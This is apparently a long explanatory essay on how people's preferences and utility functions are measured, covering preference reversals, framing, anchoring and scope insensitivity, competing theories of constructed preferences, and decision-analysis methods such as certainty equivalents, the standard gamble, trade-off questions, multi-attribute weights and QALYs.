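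Hedonists reply that all these values reduce to one, pleasure or happiness. They can accept the evolutionary story, since natural selection may have made food, friendship and discovery pleasant, which would give people many sources of pleasure but only one terminal value. Sidgwick similarly argued that the other things people prize, such as knowledge and beauty, generally produce happiness. A hedonist can also accept the repeated moment, if it is as pleasant as any alternative, and say that it dismays us because we imagine getting bored.

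The usual objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. Hedonists answer that people refuse because they distrust the machine or are attached to the lives they have. If so, people are wrong about their own reasons, which the stocking experiment shows can happen. But someone who says she only ever wants pleasure could be wrong in the same way.

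A more direct test would be to have the nurse compare two outcomes that give her equal pleasure. In one, her patients die less afraid because of her care. In the other, she wrongly believes that they do and never finds out. If she prefers the first while imagining both as equally pleasant, her utility function does not depend on her own pleasure alone. Even if she were indifferent, the interviewer could not tell from the answer "happiness" which job she should take. He would also need to know what makes her happy, which may take as long to describe as Yudkowsky's list of values. The test does not settle whether hedonism is correct as a theory of what is good, because the nurse could want other things even if pleasure were the only good.

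Some people find that their motives don't look like goals. In *On Terminal Goals and Virtue Ethics*, a forum user called Swimmer963 says that for two years, members of the rationalist community, a movement devoted to clearer reasoning, kept asking for her terminal goals. She would stammer something, then go away and try to think of some. Naming a grand goal such as saving the world would have helped her fit in, but she felt that she would be lying about her thoughts. She did recognise in herself a wish to be a certain kind of person. Loyalty, for example, had kept her in jobs and friendships that might not have looked like the best use of her time, and she feared that leaving would weaken the trait.

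One person's account can't show how common this is, but it illustrates two mistakes an interviewer could make. The first is to conclude that she had no values because she failed to name a terminal goal, when loyalty was already shaping her decisions. The second, if she had given her friends the answer they hoped for, would be to take her fluency as proof that she held the value she named.

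## Why do answers change with the way the question is asked?

An interviewer can avoid some of these problems by asking for comparisons instead of values and reasons. The nurse can say which job she would take without listing everything she cares about. But her comparisons describe her preferences only if she would give the same answer to an equivalent question in another form, and people often give different answers.

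Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), distinguishes two requirements. Description invariance means that a person's preference order does not depend on how the options are worded, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on how it is elicited. Physical measurement has the second property, since the heavier of two objects on a pan balance also gives the higher reading on a kitchen scale. If someone's answers violate either requirement, no single utility function fits them all, because a utility function puts any two options in only one order.

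In the best-known test of description invariance, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students in 1981 to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the first. The two descriptions seem to give the same outcomes, but some critics argue that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two groups were answering different questions. Tests of procedure invariance avoid this problem because the researcher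 can keep the description the same and change only the kind of answer people give.

### Preference reversals

The best-studied failure of procedure invariance involves pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

The safe bet earns an average of $3.86 per play and the long shot $3.85. Many people would rather play the safe bet but demand more money to give up the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. Suppose a player chooses the safe bet, then says she would sell it for no less than $3.50 and the long shot for no less than $7. If her prices are accurate, she finds $3.50 as good as the safe bet, the safe bet better than the long shot, and the long shot as good as $7. By transitivity, she would have to prefer $3.50 to $7.

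In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) predicted this pattern from their earlier finding that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while their prices depended mostly on the amounts of money. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of imaginary bets, spent about an hour on other work, and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) set a higher price on the other one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

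Careless mistakes don't explain these mismatches either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person truly prefers one bet but sometimes reports the opposite by mistake, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. The version that best fits their data implies that both kinds of mismatch should be equally common. But in the first experiment, people chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of responses, and did the reverse in only 3.1%.

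A second group stated the most they would pay to play each bet, and reversed less often. Sellers had priced the long shots $3.56 above their average winnings, but buyers priced them close to that average. Later experiments have usually compared choices with selling prices (Collins and James, 2015), so their reversal rates may not apply to other ways of asking for a price.

In the third experiment, fourteen men played for real money. They saw each pair three times, heard their previous answers, and could change their minds. The pricing procedure also gave them a reason to state what a bet was worth to them. Six of the men reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and another five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one student who considered the two bets above with points instead of dollars, so that $4 became 400 points. He chose the safe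 bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points, the most it could pay, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550.

With these prices, a researcher could use the student as a money pump. She sells him the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. He has lost 150 points without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the men about their inconsistent answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three after hearing about the money pump, but two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

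In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) then moved the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players, including several professional card dealers, staked their own money. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the long shot 81% of the time. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet only 10% of the time.

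The casino also offered bets that lost money on average, which players priced by saying how much they would pay to avoid playing. The long shot now carried a small chance of a large loss, and the pattern reversed. Players who had chosen the long shot over the other bet still offered more to avoid it 76% of the time. This counts against the idea that players overpriced long shots as a bargaining tactic or because they wanted to keep them and gamble, since either motive would have made them offer less to avoid the long shots.

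Economists doubted these results because they threatened the standard theory of choice. David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit them in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen possible explanations that would make reversals irrelevant to economics, including that people behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They paid participants according to their decisions, let them answer that they were indifferent, varied the order of the tasks and checked whether participants were bargaining. Reversals remained common and were more frequent in their data when people played for real money. Other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of participants and still found many reversals.

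### Circular choices or wrong prices?

A reversal can come from circular preferences, from prices that don't match the player's choices, or from both. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), separated these possibilities by adding a sure sum that fell between a person's two prices. Take the player who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3.50 and the long shot at $7, and let the sure sum be $3.75. Her choices between this sum and each bet show what went wrong:

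| Long shot or $3.75? | Safe bet or $3.75? | Source of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $3.75 | Her choices are circular |
| $3.75 | $3.75 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $3.75 | Safe bet | She overpriced one and underpriced the other |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, about the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, while overpricing the long shot alone accounted for nearly two thirds. "Overpriced" here means only that the price is too high to fit a person's choices, which may not show what she really wants.

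Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) question this diagnosis in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* The participants' payments depended on which bet they priced higher but not on the exact prices, so they had little reason to price the bets accurately. Testing with a single sure sum can also miss someone's circular preferences if the sum is outside the range where those preferences would appear.

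Random variation can cause the opposite problem by making consistent people appear to have circular preferences. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who choose a long shot over a safe bet half the time, and choose each bet over the same sure sum half the time. When the sure sum rises, they choose the long shot over it 27% of the time but the safe bet only 7% of the time. About 12 or 13 of them will choose the long shot over the sum, the sum over the safe bet and the safe bet over the long shot (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5). Only 2 or 3 will make the opposite choice in all three pairs. A researcher could mistake that difference for evidence of circular preferences.

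To get round these problems, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred prices from repeated choices. In one experiment, the long shot gave a 0.3 chance of £40 and the safer bet a 0.7 chance of £15. The 101 participants chose between each bet and nine sure sums from £4 to £12, with four scattered repetitions of every choice. They took the safer bet in 83% of direct choices. The prices inferred from their choices against sure sums also favoured the safer bet, with a median of just over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the long shot. Across the study, few people showed a reversal with prices inferred this way, and those reversals were small. The same people showed the usual strong pattern of reversals when they stated their prices directly. Circular preferences therefore seem to be a minor cause, and the main conflict is between choosing and pricing.

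### Why choosing and pricing differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk. The safe bet's $4 prize needs only a small reduction, but the long shot's $16 prize needs a large one, and people tend to reduce it too little. People choosing between the bets have no such starting number, so they can compare the bets on each feature. One participant defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half of the prize, and admitted when pressed that he hadn't been thinking about the odds.

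Tversky and his co-authors describe a more general tendency called scale compatibility, in which a feature counts for more when it is measured in the same units as the answer. Prices are in dollars, so dollar prizes should affect prices more than choices. Slovic describes a test that replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%, and the many that remained need another explanation.

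The tendency doesn't depend on risk. Tversky and colleagues offered people either $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but when asked how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, they gave a higher amount for the later one 75% of the time.

People also give more weight to the most important feature when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In one problem, respondents compared two road safety programmes. The first would hold annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the second would hold them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that made the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million as the cost of the first programme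 would presumably reject it at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

Slovic and his colleagues call this the prominence effect. Putting lives first gives a person an easy reason for a choice, but filling in the missing number forces her to decide how much money a life is worth. Governments sometimes use surveys to put a price on environmental improvements, so the effect can influence public decisions. In one comparison, 41% of respondents chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher cash value on the upgrade. A government that asked for prices could therefore favour an option its citizens would reject in a vote.

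### Arbitrary prices and uncounted birds

An irrelevant number can also affect how much people are willing to pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then gave the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the students' prices were sensible relative to one another even though the overall level was partly arbitrary.

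Later attempts to repeat these results had mixed success. A Swedish team found a clear effect with a similar design. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only a very weak effect for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis and two other colleagues repeated another of the original experiments, in which students named the payment they wanted for listening to an annoying noise. The effect was much smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. Random numbers can probably shift prices under some conditions, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

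People may also give almost the same price for very different amounts of a good, which is called scope insensitivity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds to stop migrating birds from drowning. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Respondents may picture a single oil-soaked bird and price their feelings about it, or they may name what they would usually give to a good cause. In either case, dividing $80 by 2,000 would not give the value they place on one bird.

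The economist Richard Carson replied that the survey was largely to blame. The researchers had approached people in shopping malls and told them that the deaths came to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who focused on the percentages could reasonably see little difference between them. Carson reviewed other surveys that asked different groups about different amounts of a good, and found that in most of them people would pay more for larger amounts. He argued that respondents need a clear account of what they would get and a believable way of paying for it.

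Critics reply that a rise in what people offer can be statistically detectable and still be far too small. It is hard to say how large the rise should be, because someone may value the second hundred thousand birds less than the first. A better test would ask the same person to compare different numbers of birds side by side, then check whether her separate prices add up. If she would pay $80 to save one flock, and $60 more to save another once the first was safe, she should offer about $140 to save both.

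### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about what these effects show about people's preferences. Slovic thinks that people often have no preference about complex or unfamiliar options until they are asked, and then construct one using a method that suits the task, such as adjusting a number or relying on the most important feature. If he is right, people who start with different methods should settle on different answers even after careful thought. In Ariely's noise experiment, students who had first considered a payment of 50 cents kept asking for more over repeated trials than students who had first considered 10 cents. This fits Slovic's view, although the weaker replication makes it less persuasive. Slovic and two colleagues concluded that survey designers should work more like architects helping people build their values than like archaeologists uncovering them.

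The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1991) described the view that people have a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. A woman may care about her children's health and her savings without ever having considered what a local clean-air scheme is worth to her. She thinks of different considerations when asked different questions, so she reaches different answers. The evidence that people overlook objectives they later call important fits this view. The view would be better supported if people's answers converged once they had considered the same points, whichever format they started with. On Slovic's view, there may be no common answer to converge on.

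Because people can only do so much reasoning, their answers can depend on the order of the questions even when their basic values stay fixed. MacIver's *Order dependence in preference elicitation* describes a man who can take either $100, or $200 if some solution exists to a thousand logical formulas. He takes the $100, because finding a solution would be far too much work. If someone first offers him $200 on condition that a particular solution works, he may think it worth checking. If it does work, he will choose the $200 when he gets the original offer. He wanted money and disliked long calculations throughout, but checking the solution gave him information that changed his choice.

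Plott (1996) proposed that people have coherent preferences but need practice to discover them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task may be impulsive, but become more consistent as they experience the results. The best evidence for this view comes from market experiments. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. One team's paper, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), compared choices and prices inside and outside markets to find out which of these conditions mattered. Other experimental markets did not remove the reversals. Even where prices do become consistent, traders may be copying the market price. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found signs of this when people's bids moved towards prices they had seen in earlier rounds. Plott's view would be more convincing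 if people who had practised in different markets came to the same ranking and kept it in a new task with no market price to follow.

In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) combine the two views by suggesting that people construct preferences in a new area and stabilise them with experience. They paid 84 students to listen to unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and pay. Some students first read descriptions of the sounds, some also heard them, and some chose between pairs. Preferences stabilised fastest among students whose early choices involved real trade-offs, such as more pay for a louder sound. Hard choices helped, but the students could have invented a rule during the early trials and kept using it, rather than uncovering preferences they already had.

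In *Utility Invariance Despite Labile Preferences* (1995), Mellers, Weber and colleagues argue that people's utilities can stay the same while they combine them differently in different tasks. This could produce a reversal. For example, suppose winning $4 has a utility of 0.4 and winning $16 a utility of 1, ignoring the small losses. The safe bet has about a 0.97 chance of winning $4, and the long shot has about a 0.31 chance of winning $16. Suppose also that when a player chooses between the bets, she gives the chance a weight of 0.7 and the prize's utility a weight of 0.3. The safe bet then scores 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.80, and the long shot scores 0.52. If she swaps the weights when she sets a price, her utilities for the prizes stay the same, but the long shot now scores 0.79 and the safe bet 0.57.

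If this account is right, an elicitor could still recover a person's utilities by modelling how she answers each kind of question. But a model with separate weights for every task can fit a wide range of answers, so a good fit is weak evidence. A stronger test would be to estimate her utilities from her choices and the prices she states, then use them to predict her answers in a third task.

The last explanation is that preferences are imprecise. A player may be unable to say whether the long shot is worth $3 or $7 to her, while the safe bet can't be worth more than $4. If she picks prices from the range that seems reasonable, the long shot will often get the higher one. This account also predicts that the reversals should run the other way if a researcher instead asks what chance of winning $20 would be as good as each bet. Leaving the losses aside, the answer for the long shot can't sensibly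 exceed 11/36, since $20 is better than its $16 prize, but the answer for the safe bet could be much higher, so people should tend to overvalue the safe bet. Loomes and Pogrebna report that David Butler and Graham Loomes (2007) tested this reasoning and found some evidence that people's uncertainty varied as it implies.

Imprecision alone doesn't easily explain Loomes and Pogrebna's own results, however. Participants' choices and prices were each fairly orderly, but people priced every kind of bet above the value inferred from their choices. If they were only unsure, they could have erred in either direction. The consistent upward shift suggests that setting a price also changes how people think about the bet, perhaps because they start from the prize.

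## How is a utility function measured through choices?

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, usually ask a client to compare options rather than state a utility function. For example, they might ask whether she would rather have £400 or a coin toss for £1,000. They then calculate the utilities that her answers imply. The calculation assumes that she evaluates gambles according to the expected utility formula, so the results can be wrong if she doesn't. Methods differ mainly in how much they depend on that assumption.

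### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as a given gamble. To measure the nurse's utility for windfalls of up to £1,000, an analyst first sets u(0) = 0 and u(1,000) = 1, which he can do because the zero and the unit are arbitrary. He then offers her a coin toss that pays £1,000 on heads and nothing on tails. She would rather have £500 than the toss, and would rather have the toss than £300. At £400 she is indifferent, so:

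u(400) = 0.5 × u(1,000) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5

The analyst then divides the range on each side of £400 in the same way. The nurse finds a toss between nothing and £400 as good as a sure £150, and a toss between £400 and £1,000 as good as a sure £650:

u(150) = 0.5 × u(400) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.25

u(650) = 0.5 × u(1,000) + 0.5 × u(400) = 0.75

The analyst can check these answers with a coin toss between £150 and £650. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5, so she should find it as good as £400. If she says £360 instead, either one of her answers was careless or she doesn't weigh probabilities as the formula assumes. He would show her the conflict and ask which answer she wants to change.

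The five points show that it takes £150 to move her up the first quarter of the utility scale and £350 to move her up the last, so an extra pound matters less to her when she already has more. We can also use the points to predict choices she hasn't yet faced. A gamble with a 0.6 chance of £650 and a 0.4 chance of £150 has an expected utility of 0.55, so she should prefer it to a sure £400.

Naming a certainty equivalent is like pricing a bet, and people tend to price bets higher than their choices imply. So it helps to narrow down the amount through a series of choices, as the analyst did with £500 and £300. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, used choices in their experiment because earlier evidence suggested that choices give more consistent results.

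The nurse's answers of £150 and £650 both depend on her answer of £400, so a mistake in that answer would affect every later point. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, criticise the usual methods because the resulting utilities depend on the probability the analyst happens to use. If the analyst had offered the nurse a 0.25 chance of £1,000 instead of a coin toss, he might have drawn a different curve for her.

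### The standard gamble

In the standard gamble, which gave the traveller's utility for Bangkok, the analyst fixes the sure outcome and varies the chance of the best one. The analyst asks the nurse what probability p of winning £1,000, with nothing otherwise, she finds as good as a sure £400. Her utility for £400 is p. If her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, she should answer 0.25 for £150, 0.5 for £400 and 0.75 for £650.

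Each of these questions is independent of the others, so an error in one answer doesn't affect the rest. The method also works for outcomes that can't be raised or lowered by small amounts, such as the nurse's clinic job. But people usually give higher probabilities than their certainty equivalents imply. The nurse might say she needs a 0.7 chance of £1,000 before she would give up £400, although she has already said a 0.5 chance is just as good as the £400.

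Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested whether the two kinds of question give consistent answers. Some people first gave a certainty equivalent for a gamble, and later gave the probability that would make the gamble as good as that amount. Others answered in the opposite order. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments, which covered both gains and losses.

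A distorted sense of probability can't explain this mismatch by itself. Suppose the nurse treats a 0.5 chance as if it were 0.4. She would then find £400 as good as the toss because u(400) = 0.4. When the analyst later asked which chance made the gamble as good as £400, she should still answer 0.5, because she would treat that chance as 0.4 again.

Hershey and Schoemaker instead propose that people change their point of comparison. When the sure £400 stays fixed, the nurse may start to think of it as hers, and see the gamble as a chance to gain £600 or lose £400. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, so she asks for better odds. Random error can also bias the answers, but not in the pattern they observed. Regret could not explain the pattern alone, and neither could anchoring on a number or any of the other three explanations they simulated.

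### The trade-off method

Analysts can avoid some of these problems by comparing gambles with other gambles. In McCord and de Neufville's method, the nurse might find a 0.5 chance of £400 as good as a 0.25 chance of £1,000, where both gambles otherwise pay nothing. Then 0.5 × u(400) = 0.25, so u(400) = 0.5. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2011) supports this approach with an experiment in which expected utility described people's choices well when nothing was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants.

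This calculation still assumes that people take the stated probabilities at face value. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, designed a method that doesn't. In one experiment, they asked students and medical residents to imagine having one of two diseases, without knowing which. They had to choose an operation immediately, and would live for the following number of years in normal health:

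| | If disease 1 | If disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | 5 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | x₁ years |

Each participant filled in the value of x₁ that made the operations equally good. The researchers then replaced the 6 with that person's answer and asked for a new value, x₂. The average answers were 11.3 years for x₁ and 17.0 years for x₂.

To see what these answers reveal, let a participant give disease 2 a weight of q and disease 1 a weight of r. Her first answer means that:

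q × u(x₁) + r × u(2) = q × u(6) + r × u(5)

We can rearrange this as:

q × [u(x₁) − u(6)] = r × [u(5) − u(2)]

Her second answer gives:

q × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = r × [u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal. Dividing both by q gives u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(6), so the extra years from x₁ to x₂ are worth as much to her as the extra years from 6 to x₁. Repeating the question produces a series of durations equally spaced in utility.

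The value of q doesn't matter as long as it is positive and stays the same. It could be an accurate probability, a bad guess or a distorted version of a stated chance. In some theories, people also weight an outcome differently depending on whether it is the better or worse one in the gamble. The method still works under those theories if the ranking stays the same, as it does here because disease 2 always gave the longer life.

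Wakker and Deneffe asked for four durations and set the utility of 6 years to 0 and that of the longest duration, 31.5 years on average, to 1. They then used certainty equivalents and the standard gamble on the same scale. If people followed expected utility, all three methods would agree, but the average answers did not:

| | Utility 0.25 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years by the trade-off method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
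| Years by certainty equivalents | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Standard gamble utility of the trade-off years | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The certainty equivalents were somewhat low, and the standard gamble gave a utility more than twice as high at the first point. These averages come from 41 participants, 20 of whom also answered the standard gamble questions.

In a second experiment, about investments, the standard gamble again gave utilities that were too high, but the certainty equivalents didn't differ significantly from the trade-off answers. An analyst who trusted the standard gamble would conclude that the utility of life years levels off much faster than the utility of money. The trade-off method gave similar curves for both, which suggests that people reacted more strongly to the gamble when their lives were at stake.

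There is no independent measure of the participants' utilities to confirm that the trade-off curve is correct. The choices were hypothetical, and the trade-off questions always came first. Participants could also avoid thinking by adding the same number each time, as 16 of 81 did across the two experiments. Trade-off questions are harder to understand, and random errors build up because each question uses the previous answer. Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be about three times as large as in the first.

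*Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) points out that the method also has to treat gains and losses separately. It can show how quickly the utility of each levels off, but putting the two on one scale requires further questions.

### Correcting the answers

Analysts can try to remove the bias from the answers instead of changing the questions. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes a correction based on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, weight probabilities unevenly and count losses more heavily than gains.

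Suppose the nurse says in a standard gamble that a sure £400 is as good as a 0.7 chance of £1,000. If £400 is her reference point, the gamble offers a gain worth 1 − u(400) and a loss worth u(400). She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × [1 − u(400)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(400)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights she gives to the chances of gaining and losing, and λ shows how much more heavily she counts losses. Solving for the utility gives:

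u(400) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman proposed the weighting function w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). They estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and λ at 2.25. With these values, the 0.7 chance of winning counts as 0.53 and the 0.3 chance of losing as 0.33. The nurse's utility for £400 is therefore 0.53 / (0.53 + 2.25 × 0.33) = 0.42, well below the 0.7 she seemed to report.

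Her certainty equivalent also needs correcting. When she compares the coin toss with sure sums, she may take £0 as her reference point, so that both prizes are gains. The 0.5 chance of £1,000 then gets a weight of 0.42, so u(400) is also 0.42. Someone with this utility and typical biases would give both of the nurse's conflicting answers. The same weights would lead her to value the toss between £150 and £650 at about £360 instead of £400, so the analyst's consistency check can detect distorted probabilities as well as careless answers.

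In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancies between the two methods. It worked less well in the 2005 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues, which asked 65 economics students in Spain to value two states of poor health by five methods, in sessions at least a week apart. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, between four and seven of the ten pairs of methods still differed significantly, depending on the health state and duration. Parameters fitted to the new data reduced this to between one and four.

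The correction also applies typical values to a particular person, so it will make the nurse's answers less accurate if she isn't especially averse to losses. The 2001 paper recommends it only when an analyst can't discuss the biases with the client. Even with an accurate estimate of her loss aversion, the analyst would still have to decide whether to correct for it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker treat expected utility as the standard for good decisions and departures from it as bias, but the nurse might say on reflection that losing £400 is worse for her than failing to gain it.

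### Choices with several attributes

Jobs differ in many ways, and an analyst can't ask about every combination of attributes. Four attributes with five levels each would give 625 possible jobs. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out ways to build the utility function from smaller parts.

The analyst first asks the nurse for her objectives, using prompts because people forget so many. She lists salary, free weekends, a short commute, time with her children and time with each patient. He then asks why each one matters. She wants free weekends and a short commute to have more time with her children, so counting all three would count that time three times. Of the three, he keeps time with her children as the objective and, because the commutes are similar, measures it by the number of free weekends a month.

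Keeney later named the practice of working out objectives before comparing options "value-focused thinking." This can also suggest new options. Once the nurse sees that the hospice's main drawback is the time away from her children, she might ask for two free weekends a month.

The analyst next tests whether he can score the attributes separately and add up the results. He offers the nurse two gambles:

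- Gamble A: an even chance of a £40,000 job with four free weekends or a £30,000 job with none.
- Gamble B: an even chance of a £40,000 job with no free weekends or a £30,000 job with four.

Both gambles give the same chance of each salary and each number of weekends. They differ only in how these go together. If she is indifferent, then u(40,000, 4) + u(30,000, 0) = u(40,000, 0) + u(30,000, 4). Rearranging gives:

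u(40,000, 4) − u(40,000, 0) = u(30,000, 4) − u(30,000, 0)

Free weekends therefore add the same amount of utility at either salary. If this holds for all levels of both attributes, the attributes satisfy additive independence, and the analyst can add their separate utilities.

The nurse might prefer gamble B because it never leaves her with both a low salary and no free weekends. Simple addition would then be wrong, but the analyst can still measure the attributes separately if a weaker condition holds. Her choices between gambles on salary must not depend on how many weekends she has free, and her choices between gambles on weekends must not depend on her salary. Her utility then has the form:

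u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are her utilities for salary and weekends, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and k₁ and k₂ are their weights. If both weights are 0.6, a job that is best on one attribute and worst on the other scores 0.6. A job that is best on both scores 1, so improving the second attribute from worst to best adds only 0.4. Gamble B has an expected utility of 0.6 and gamble A only 0.5, which fits her preference for B.

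If simple addition does work, the analyst can find swing weights. He asks the nurse to imagine a job that pays £30,000, has no free weekends and gives her ten minutes with each patient, and then asks which one feature she would most like to move to its best level. She would first raise the time per patient to thirty minutes, so he gives that swing 100 points. She rates the swing to four free weekends at 60 points and the swing to £40,000 at 40. He divides each score by the total of 200 to get weights of 0.5 for time per patient, 0.3 for free weekends and 0.2 for salary.

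Direct ratings may not match the gambles she would accept, so the analyst checks them by translating the weights into choices. A job with thirty minutes per patient, but the worst salary and no free weekends, scores 0.5, so she should find it as good as an even chance of getting either the best or the worst job on all three attributes.

The weights also imply an exchange rate between money and free weekends. If we assume for simplicity that each extra pound and each extra weekend adds a constant amount, one free weekend a month is worth 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 and £1,000 a year is worth 0.2 / 10 = 0.02. She should therefore be willing to give up £3,750 a year for one more free weekend a month. If that sounds far too much to her, she and the analyst can revisit the ratings.

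### How important is salary?

The nurse's weight of 0.2 for salary applies only to the range from £30,000 to £40,000. To see why, leave out time with patients and compare salary with free weekends alone. At her exchange rate, four free weekends are worth £15,000 a year. If we count £1,000 as one point, the weights for a narrow and a wide salary range are:

| Salary range | Points for the full salary range | Points for four free weekends | Weight of salary |
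|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 to £33,000 | 3 | 15 | 3/18 = 0.17 |
| £30,000 to £60,000 | 30 | 15 | 30/45 = 0.67 |

Salary looks unimportant in the first case and dominant in the second, although the nurse would make the same trades in both. So the question "how important is salary?" can't be answered without knowing which salaries are possible.

If she ignores the range, the analyst will get her exchange rate wrong. Suppose she always says salary deserves 40% of the weight and weekends 60%. Four free weekends would then be worth £4,500 (£3,000 × 0.6 / 0.4) with the narrow range and £45,000 with the wide one. Surveys that ask people to rate the importance of wealth or family have the same problem, because one respondent may be picturing a small pay rise and another the difference between poverty and comfort.

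### Valuing health

Health services use these methods to compare treatments that affect both how long people live and how well. They calculate quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, by multiplying years of life by the utility of the person's health, on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0. Ten years at a utility of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

In a standard gamble for health, a respondent might choose between living ten years with a painful condition and taking a treatment that gives her ten years of full health if it works and kills her immediately if it fails. If she is indifferent when the chance of success is 0.8, the condition has a utility of 0.8. Problems with the standard gamble can make this value too high, which makes curing the condition look less useful than it is.

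The 2005 experiment shows how large the effect can be. For 24 years with moderate pain, moderate anxiety and some trouble walking and washing, the students' median standard gamble gave a utility of 0.68. When they compared two gambles, they found a 0.35 chance of those 24 years as good as a 0.17 chance of 24 years in full health, with death otherwise in both cases. That gives a utility of 0.17 / 0.35 = 0.49. Curing the condition for 24 years would be worth about 8 QALYs by the standard gamble and about 12 by the comparison of two gambles.

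The QALY calculation also assumes that a condition has the same utility however long it lasts. The standard gamble answers violated this assumption, with the median rising from 0.58 for 13 years to 0.72 for 38. When both options were gambles, the median hardly changed with duration. For the worse of the two health states, which also left people unable to carry out their usual activities, the researchers had to exclude 19 of the 65 students because their answers implied they didn't always prefer living longer. A QALY model can't represent someone who would accept five years in a state but not twenty, because it gives every year in that state the same value.

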